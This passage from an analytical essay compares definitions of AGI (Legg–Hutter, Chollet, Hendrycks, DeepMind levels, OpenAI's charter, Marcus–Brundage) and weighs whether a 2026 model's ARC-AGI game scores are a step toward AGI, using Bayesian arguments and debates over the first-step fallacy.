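Evidence that a skill transfers should also all come from the same system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, came from a more capable internal model, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. If one model wins games and another proves theorems, neither has shown transfer between the two tasks. AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several abilities that researchers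 have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

### What wordless grids leave out

Because ARC-AGI avoids language, it leaves out much of human reasoning. People use language to interpret ambiguous instructions, weigh conflicting testimony and explain why a conclusion follows. A grid puzzle has a fixed answer, and the solver doesn't have to justify it.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou make a related objection to tests that grade only the final answer. They found that models often made errors in proofs that the same models could recognise when shown the faulty step on its own. A score based only on completed grids can't reveal this kind of inconsistency.

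A good reply to the objection about language is that models have had a great deal of practice with text, so a test in words gives them more chances to rely on something they have read. ARC-AGI should give them fewer such chances. That makes it a useful complement to tests of reasoning in language, but a high score on it can't replace them.

Most of the grid scores also depend on presenting a visual puzzle as text. Yang, Li and Wang list OpenAI's o4-mini at 70.8% on ConceptARC with the grids as text and 8.1% with them as images, a drop much like o3's. Newer models probably interpret images better. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for Sol. But finding a button on a screen is a different task from working out a rule from pictures, so Astra's score doesn't show whether it would solve the image puzzles that earlier models failed.

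## What "general intelligence" is taken to mean

The fourth premise of the argument is that general intelligence needs rule induction, so a gain in rule induction brings AGI closer. Most definitions of general intelligence include rule induction, but its importance varies. It is worth at most four points in a hundred under one definition and is close to the core of intelligence under another.

Definitions also differ in whether they measure how many kinds of things a system can do or how well it does them. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

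### Legg and Hutter: reaching goals in any environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would work for people, dogs and machines alike. They treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. (They use rewards because nobody can explain a task to a dog in words.)

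In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

Their formula combines the agent's results in every possible environment:

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)     summed over every environment μ in E
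```

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its *universal intelligence*.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
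- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

The weights favour simple environments because the definition is meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We choose 10 because its rule is simpler, and the weights ensure that this preference leads to more reward on average.

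Rule induction is therefore central to this definition. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

However, a gain in only one family of environments adds little. Let F be all grid puzzles, and suppose a new model does better than an old one on those and exactly as well everywhere else. The terms outside F cancel, which leaves:

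```
Υ(new) − Υ(old) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · [V(new, μ) − V(old, μ)]     over μ in F
                ≤ Σ 2^(−K(μ))                               over μ in F
```

The second line holds because V can't rise by more than 1, so the new model can gain at most the summed weight of the family. Suppose the shortest program for every grid puzzle starts with the same 200 bits, only about 25 characters of code, which set up the grid, the colours and the scoring. All the grid puzzles together would then weigh at most 2^(−200), which has 60 zeros after the decimal point.

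Legg and Hutter say that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower on their measure of intelligence than a very basic program that just records which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess is a single environment with a small weight in the score, and Deep Blue does badly elsewhere. The basic program gains some reward in almost any environment with some structure.

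By this definition, a gain in rule induction is large only if it transfers to other tasks. But the definition also gives tiny weights to medicine and contract law, because they too take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. So their measure is a poor guide to which gains would matter to us.

Nobody can calculate the score either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 10-bit difference changes a weight about a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)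 supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects using simplicity to justify the weights.

### Chollet: learning a lot from a little

François Chollet's definition, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is the basis of the ARC-AGI tests. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking three things into account:

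- *Priors* are what the system knows about the tasks before it starts, such as Core Knowledge in people or the grid operations that a programmer writes for a search program.
- *Experience* is the practice it gets.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much the final test differs from what it practised.

Roughly, a system scores higher on this measure the more skill it reaches and the harder the generalisation, and lower the more built-in knowledge and experience it needed. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after 10 practice rounds and the other after 10 million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet accounts for knowledge and experience because developers can raise skill as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or practice data.

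He also separates the system that learns from the program it produces. In a grid puzzle, intelligence belongs to whatever turns the demonstrations into a program, while the finished program has only a fixed skill.

This definition strongly favours rule induction from a few examples. Three demonstrations provide very little experience, Core Knowledge is meant to equalise the priors, and each puzzle has a new rule, which makes it hard to generalise from earlier ones.

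But a score on such puzzles doesn't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because it isn't adjusted for experience, and a model may have trained on hundreds of thousands of generated puzzles. The move count in ARC-AGI-3 covers experience during a game but not earlier training. In his 2019 paper, Chollet advises against using this kind of test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Current language models know far more than Core Knowledge, so their scores would have to be lowered by an amount that nobody knows how to calculate.

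Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to a scope of tasks. He rejects the single scale Legg and Hutter proposed for all agents, and thinks researchers should compare AI with people on tasks that matter to people. He doesn't claim his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems fair, since we also call people intelligent for what they can already do, however long it took them to learn it.

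### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten equal parts

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They divide cognition into ten domains, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed through more than a century of factor analysis. Each domain is worth 10%. They scored two OpenAI models:

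| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

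The website of Hendrycks and colleagues also gives scores for only these two models.

Rule induction is part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 4% of the total score. It is tested with private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker picks the figure that completes a pattern. Half the marks are for puzzles described in words and half for puzzles shown as pictures. On each half, a system gets 1% for reaching the median human score or 2% for reaching the 90th percentile.

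A further 1% is for adaptation, measured by a card-sorting game in which the player must infer the rule from feedback and notice when it changes without warning. The remaining 5% covers deduction, planning, and working out what other people know or believe.

GPT-5 had 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, including 2 of the 4 for induction. A perfect reasoning score would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%. Even a system that started with no reasoning points could gain at most 10.

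That limit applies only to reasoning's direct contribution. If better reasoning also improved a system's mathematics or its use of images, the total would rise through those domains too. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't want to assume the same of AI systems, so they gave the domain no extra weight. Its small weight therefore doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant.

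*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with fixing its domains in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing a favourable subset. It also notes that the definition measures coverage of domains and doesn't require transfer to new conditions.

### Morris and colleagues: levels of performance

Google DeepMind proposed its *Levels of AGI* in a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes the scheme's two main terms. *Performance* is how a system compares with people at a given task, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. The scheme combines the two, so DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso" in performance but narrow in generality.

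*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives these thresholds for a general system:

| Level | Performance needed on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Below these is "Emerging AGI", the level the scheme gives to AI systems from about 2024.

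Since a system has to reach the threshold on most tasks, excelling at one adds little. Suppose there are 100 tasks, "most" means 51, and a model has reached the median skilled adult on 40 of them, including grid puzzles. If it then improves from the 60th to the 99th percentile on the puzzles, its level stays the same. To move up a level, it needs to reach the median on 11 more tasks.

But *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that, under the scheme, general systems should be able to perform "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning new skills. Rule induction is plausibly part of that. A system that can't do it might not count as general, but one that already does it very well would gain little from further improvement.

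*Defining AI Agents* also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. DeepMind has since moved to a more detailed framework of its own. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents it and says that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

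### OpenAI's charter: economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By this definition, rule induction counts only as far as it helps systems do such work. A small gain that let a system take over many jobs could therefore matter more than a large gain that only improved its scores on grid puzzles.

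Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions in general, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The iPhone objection applies less to the charter's wording, since "most" work includes many kinds of task, but people must still decide which work to count and how to compare performance.

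Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses another business definition, which the consultancy published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Because learning is required, rule induction has a larger role here than in the charter.

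### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

1. Follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and conflicts.
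2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
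8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays in the same way.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges decides. The tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, though developers may do some tailoring within reasonable limits, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

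Only task 4 tests rule induction directly. Scientific discovery also requires it, along with many other abilities. A system that played unfamiliar games perfectly but could do nothing else would fail the other seven tasks.

Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two need expert ability, and four would stretch even the most proficient people. An ordinary adult would therefore score about four out of ten. An adult who was also an expert lawyer and programmer would score six and still need two achievements of the kind that win a Nobel or a Pulitzer. A reader of the bet commented that tasks 7 to 9 verge on superintelligence, and Forrester makes much the same complaint.

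The objection is right if the tasks define AGI, because almost nobody would meet that definition. But Marcus and Brundage claim only that passing would be strong evidence of generality. They don't say that failing would be evidence against it, and a system that managed seven of the tasks could still be very general.

### A solver that forgets overnight

A hypothetical system can work out the rule of any new puzzle or game. Its developers can teach it anything they like before release, but after that it resets every midnight and loses everything it has learned or written down that day. How close is it to AGI?

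This partly depends on what else it can do. The table lists two versions, one that can only solve puzzles and one that also matches a well-educated adult at everything except keeping new memories.

| Definition | Solves puzzles only | Also has an educated adult's other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Far: at most the summed weight of puzzles | Possibly near, if most rewards come before midnight |
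| Chollet | Near for puzzles, far for human tasks in general | Near for skills it can learn in a day, far for the rest |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Far: about 5% | Near: 90% |
| Morris and colleagues | Far: narrow, though perhaps superhuman | Unclear: does learning a skill include keeping it? |
| OpenAI's charter | Far | Far, since most jobs continue from one day to the next |
| Forrester | Far | Near, if learning within one session is enough |
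| Marcus and Brundage | Far: one task | Far: about four tasks |

In Legg and Hutter's formula, forgetting does no harm in an environment that gives its rewards early. For example, if the maximum reward on turn k is 2^(−k), more than 99.9% of the total available reward comes in the first ten turns. Other environments give rewards late and only to agents that remember, and nobody can calculate the combined weight of these environments.

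For Chollet, the problem is that many human skills build on one another. A person who knows Spanish learns Portuguese faster, but this system would start from scratch unless its developers had taught it Spanish before release.

Forrester's answer comes from its assessment of Astra, where it says that the model's "learning dies with the run" but gives it a bare pass for self-learning. Its criteria also include related tasks that last several days, which would be difficult for a system that doesn't retain what it learned from one day to the next.

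The ten tasks are unusual because forgetting hardly matters for most of them. A fast system could watch a film, learn a game or draft a legal brief in a day, and no task requires remembering another. The second version fails because it lacks exceptional talent.

The 90% is the most debatable answer. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information can be generally intelligent, and therefore objects to equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the problem. They say a system with this score would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with the total.

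The total is also only one way to combine the domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that it is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can offset weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give this system zero. GPT-5 would get zero too, because it also scored nothing for storing long-term memories.

Zero seems too harsh, because people with severe amnesia can still reason well, and we don't conclude that they have lost their general intelligence. They usually had years to learn before the amnesia began, but a model's training can supply something similar. The imagined system has no memory of anything that has happened since training, such as what a client asked for yesterday or how the last experiment went. It could therefore give excellent advice on a self-contained problem but still be poor at working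 on a long project.

Letting a system keep notes would change whether it meets some of these definitions. An employer wouldn't much care whether a system stored its memories in its weights or in a file, so good notes might bring it much closer to the charter's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory in a new session with external tools switched off, which would presumably rule out notes. They argue that very long inputs and outside search can hide a missing ability, and that long inputs take too much computation and are too unreliable for work that builds up over weeks. The dispute over Astra's two harnesses raised the same question of whether to judge the network alone or together with the software that stores its memories.

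### No agreed test

In September 2026, AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The list starts with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It also includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design, and the Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people do. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models.

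One proposal on the list, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, is closer to Legg and Hutter's idea. It generates interactive environments automatically and can work with agents of very different speeds and abilities.

Defining general intelligence as passing one of these tests wouldn't solve the problem, as Legg and Hutter explain with the example of randomness. Statisticians check whether a sequence is random by looking for many kinds of pattern. If "random" only meant passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all but had a different pattern. Similarly, a developer could pass a fixed test of general intelligence by training a system for each task on it.

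## What makes a gain a step toward AGI

Two people can agree on a definition of AGI and on the claim that GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games about as efficiently as humans do, but still disagree about whether this is a step toward AGI, often because they mean different things by "step".

### Four meanings of "step"

A gain can be a step toward AGI in at least four ways:

- *Part*: it supplies something that AGI needs.
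- *Evidence*: it makes it more likely that AGI is near.
- *Route*: it comes from a method that will lead to AGI if people keep improving it.
- *Gap*: it reduces the distance between AI and people on a stated measure.

A gain can be a step in one of these ways but not in the others. A car needs wheels, but we can't tell from a good wheel how soon someone will invent an engine, and improving the wheel won't produce one. Similarly, when icecuber's brute-force search program reached about 20% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, it narrowed the gap on that test more than any language model had, but hardly anyone thinks that longer lists of grid operations lead to AGI.

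The argument from puzzle scores to AGI relies on this ambiguity. If general intelligence needs rule induction, then getting better at rule induction improves one component of it. But the conclusion that AGI is now closer sounds like a claim about time, and to support that claim, the gain must also be evidence that AGI will arrive sooner or lie on a route that leads to it.

ARC Prize mostly talks about gaps. It describes the aim of its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The size of that gap depends on how we measure efficiency. Counted in moves, Astra has closed it on ARC-AGI-3. Counted in money, people are still far ahead. If we count only the electricity a player's brain uses, which ARC Prize prices at 0.067 cents per game, they are ahead by a factor of nearly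 half a million. (That last comparison flatters people, because Astra's price also has to cover chips, staff and profit.)

### A high score as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for treating a gain as evidence. Let "near" mean that AGI arrives within five years, and "high" mean that a model gets a high score on a test like ARC-AGI-3. Then:

```
                              P(near) · P(high | near)
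P(near | high) = ---------------------------------------------------------
                 P(near) · P(high | near) + P(not near) · P(high | not near)
```

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose someone is 20% confident that AGI is near. They think a high score is 90% likely if AGI is near and 30% likely if it isn't. After a high score, their confidence should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%.

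Now suppose they learn that developers trained the model on thousands of similar games. That training makes a high score likely whether or not AGI is near, so they raise the 30% to 70%. Their confidence becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or 24%, which is hardly more than they started with. Only the explanation for the score differs between the two cases.

These numbers are invented, but the table shows how the same result affects people with different starting points:

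| Confidence before the test | After a high score | After a high score with special training | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| 20% | 43% | 24% | 3% |
| 60% | 82% | 66% | 18% |

The last column uses the first set of assumptions, so a low score has a 10% chance if AGI is near and a 70% chance if it isn't. A high score then triples the odds that AGI is near, and a low score divides them by seven, so a low score is the stronger evidence.

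Before the test, a person's confidence that AGI is near has to equal the average of the confidence they would have after each outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. So anyone who would take a low score as evidence that AGI is far away has to take a high score as at least some evidence that it is near.

Companies can also run a test several times and report the best result, which, like special training, makes a high score more likely even when AGI is far off. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists before launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published figure was 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI at Stanford, attribute such changes in OpenAI's figures to "benchmaxxing", which means adjusting and repeating tests to get the highest score.

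A simpler explanation for this change may be that OpenAI switched rows in ARC Prize's table, which lists 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort. Either way, the 1.3-point difference has almost no bearing on AGI, and training on similar games could matter far more.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 80 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, a test of workplace tasks that uses chess-style Elo ratings. On the usual Elo formula, Sol would win about 61% of direct comparisons. Live Science reports that Astra also did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These losses would be surprising if Astra had gained a broad new ability, so they should reduce some of the confidence based on its game results.

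### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Taking every gain as a sign that the method leads to AGI is what critics call the *first-step fallacy*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, described it as the belief that AI research has been moving slowly along a continuum since its first programs, so any improvement counts as progress toward the goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

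Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in a 2021 essay on why AI is harder than people think. The first of the four fallacies she identifies is the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples include descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step in an AI revolution and of GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence.

The monkey gets closer to the moon by climbing a tree. A 30-metre tree removes a little under one ten-millionth of the distance, and a taller tree would remove more. But there is a limit to how tall trees grow, so climbing them can't get the monkey to the moon.

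Some small first steps do lead to the larger goal, however. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose only about 12 metres, which is lower than many monkeys can climb. Forty-three years later, a much larger liquid-fuelled rocket took people to the moon. Comparing only heights in 1926 would have wrongly suggested that climbing was the more promising way to get there.

People who understood rockets had a better way to judge. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach, given its exhaust speed and how much of its mass is fuel. The equation showed that leaving the Earth by rocket was possible in principle, which no one could have shown for climbing trees.

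AI researchers have no equation of that kind for general intelligence. They can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but they don't know what level of text prediction, if any, would amount to AGI. Without one, the best available evidence is whether a method keeps working when the problem changes. Reasoning models have done better on this test than the fallacy alone would suggest, since they have reached high scores on long grid puzzles and then on interactive games.

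It isn't clear that this was one method, though. o3-preview relied on long written reasoning, and Astra's best scores also depended on the software that managed its memory. If each new kind of task needs another addition, progress could still stop at the first kind for which nobody finds the right one. So the first-step fallacy is a good reason not to infer a route to general intelligence from a single gain, but it isn't evidence that language models can't lead there.

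### The wrong road

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks they are much more like the tree. In 2023 he called large language models an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI.

One of his arguments from that time uses the same kind of arithmetic as the exact scoring of a grid. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover once that happens. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with this probability:

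P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model got one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time, and much longer answers would almost never be correct.

This formula fits reasoning models badly. In its cheaper setting, o3-preview wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt at a grid puzzle. Under the formula, an attempt that long would have even a 50% chance of success only if the fatal error rate were below about one in 80,000 tokens. More likely, the model made mistakes and corrected them, which the formula doesn't allow for. Claude Opus 4.5 did this when it noticed that its solution broke one of a puzzle's constraints.

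LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more data through sight than the largest language models have from text. He wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world, not just which word comes next. High ARC-AGI scores don't refute his argument, because the benchmark's grid puzzles and games test almost none of what people learn by handling objects and moving around.

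François Chollet made a different complaint on a podcast in 2024, saying that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that OpenAI's success led companies to stop publishing their best research and drew nearly everyone into working on language models.

Improving language models could bring AGI closer every year and still delay it, if other methods would have made more progress with the same people and money.

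Chollet's claim of a five-to-ten-year delay to AGI can't be tested, because no one can rerun the 2020s without ChatGPT. But the sooner language models lead to AGI, the harder the claim is to believe. If they did so in 2030, the claim would imply that the field would otherwise have reached AGI between 2020 and 2025, which few researchers would accept. People who expect AGI soon from language models therefore have a reason to reject the claim that people who expect the method to stall do not have.

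Chollet's research lab, NDEA, plans to build an alternative that works somewhat like a software engineer, according to The Decoder. The system would assemble solutions from existing pieces of code and add any useful new abstractions it discovered to its library for later problems. It should then need little extra training for each new challenge.

### The case that AGI is already here

The best-known argument that AGI has arrived appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* identifies the four authors as two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

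They begin by assuming that people have general intelligence, and they try to judge machines as we judge each other. We don't give a new colleague one decisive test of general intelligence. We talk to them and see what they can do, and our confidence grows as they manage harder things. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes the three levels of evidence that the essay uses:

| Level | What it requires |
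|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

The essay credits the best language models with the first two levels. It doesn't require the superhuman level for general intelligence, because very few people would meet it and we don't conclude that everyone else lacks it.

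For the first level, Chen and colleagues cite a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual human participants. For the second, they cite gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems proved together with leading mathematicians, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments supported.

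This argument is stronger than one based on a single benchmark. A trick might explain success in conversation or in mathematics, but it is harder to think of one that explains all of these successes. However, the evidence comes mainly from tasks with many examples in text.

ARC-AGI-3 came out a month later, and the best language model scored 0.50%. Members of the public finished about 42% of their attempts at its easier public games. The best models' failure to learn the games is a reason to doubt that they were already generally intelligent.

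The lack of memory in the test software doesn't fully explain the models' low scores, because OpenAI's better settings only roughly tripled Sol's score, and tripling 0.50% gives 1.5%. A better defence of the essay is that a person can be generally intelligent and hopeless at video games. Chen and colleagues say that human general intelligence "admits degrees", so one striking weakness need not disqualify a system. That is reasonable, but it also means that a single failure can't be strong evidence against their view, and a single success shouldn't be treated as strong evidence for it either.

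If they are right, Astra's gain is an improvement in something that is already AGI, much as a generally intelligent person might get better at games. It therefore isn't a step toward AGI in any of the four senses.

Other people had said the same before Astra. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* mentions two of them, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and the physicist who coined the term AGI. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the chips that much of the AI industry depends on, though that doesn't make it false.

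OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful than the headlines at Astra's launch on 3 September. He told reporters that when people look back in a few years at when AGI was created, "I think it's going to be about this time". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) says that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" but did not claim that OpenAI had measured AGI and found it in Astra.

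Bauschard compares this to dating the smartphone era from a first phone that lacked most of today's features. We call that phone the beginning only because of the phones that followed. If systems like Astra stopped improving next year, nobody would say that the AGI era had begun in September 2026. Brockman's claim is therefore a prediction about the route to AGI, which Astra's scores can support but not confirm. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI" because it has yet to show open-ended invention or superiority at most economically valuable work.

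### Replies on benchmarks and definitions

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' example of the trained pigeons was about the process behind behaviour. They also respond to the Nature essay's evidence and definition.

They object that people can game benchmarks, including the Turing test. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that pretended to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled about a third of the judges in a 2014 contest by exploiting their low expectations. The essay's evidence is stronger, since GPT-4.5's 73% is more than twice as high and the model was more convincing than the real people, but Turing test results still depend on the judges as well as the machine.

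Their medical example is more worrying. In research from 2025, models still answered medical questions accurately when key information was missing, but became unreliable when the questions were changed slightly. The network that solved RAVEN puzzles without being given the grid was similar. A model that answers correctly without the information needed to work out the answer must be relying on something else, and a doctor couldn't count on that to work with the next patient.

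Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence that they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and only a minority of companies report meaningful returns.

The economic evidence is weaker than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast based on what earlier systems could do, and companies can take years to reorganise around a technology that works. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also criticise others for redefining AGI in economic terms. They can still use economic results as evidence without contradicting themselves, because evidence for AGI need not be part of its definition, but they then need to explain why poor returns reflect a lack of intelligence rather than high prices, legal risk or slow management.

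They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that the essay weakens that definition. They think current systems fall short of the original meaning because those systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up problems and check the answers.

Some of these requirements don't come from the Legg and Hutter definition they cite. There, the environment supplies the rewards, so an agent doesn't need persistent goals of its own. The complaint about human help is stronger. It applies only partly to Astra, which worked out the goals of ARC-AGI-3's games without being told them, but people still built the games, started each run and decided what counted as winning.

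*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the essay treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing, which may explain why this argument is hard to settle. If AGI has come to mean something more demanding, both sides could be right. Today's systems might have a degree of general intelligence, as the essay says, and still not be what people spent decades calling AGI. The remaining disagreement would be about what the word means, and resolving it would not change the facts about reliability and human help.

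### Marcus on Astra

Gary Marcus, one of the critics who replied to the essay, was surprisingly positive about Astra, which he thinks looks like a genuine advance. Participants in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, quote his "hot take". He has campaigned for almost a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and he finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product appears to create and use them.

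A symbolic model of this kind represents objects and rules explicitly, as Astra's notes on its games did. Marcus has long argued for *neurosymbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises his view that language models won't reach AGI without symbolic methods, and that AI companies have quietly started using them while publicly claiming that scale is enough.

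Astra supports his claim that explicit symbols help a system learn and plan in an unfamiliar world, but it doesn't clearly support his claim that developers have to add symbolic machinery to the network. With the Standard harness, Astra had no code interpreter and nobody supplied its notation, so a trained network apparently produced the symbols by itself.

A defender of scaling could therefore cite the same notes as evidence for their view, arguing that ordinary training was enough to produce symbolic behaviour. To decide between these readings, we would need to know how OpenAI built and trained Astra. Marcus says he is disappointed that OpenAI hasn't explained this.

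Marcus also calls his post very tentative and thinks the key question is how robust Astra's new ability is. He expects Astra to do best where software can check the answers, and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. So he considers Astra a step toward AGI because it uses a component he thinks AGI needs, but he doesn't claim that AGI is near.

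### Whether Chollet moved the goalposts

Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of holding hypotheses that "retreat before each new success, always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". Chollet is a good test case for this accusation because he said a lot about ARC-AGI-3 before models could play it.

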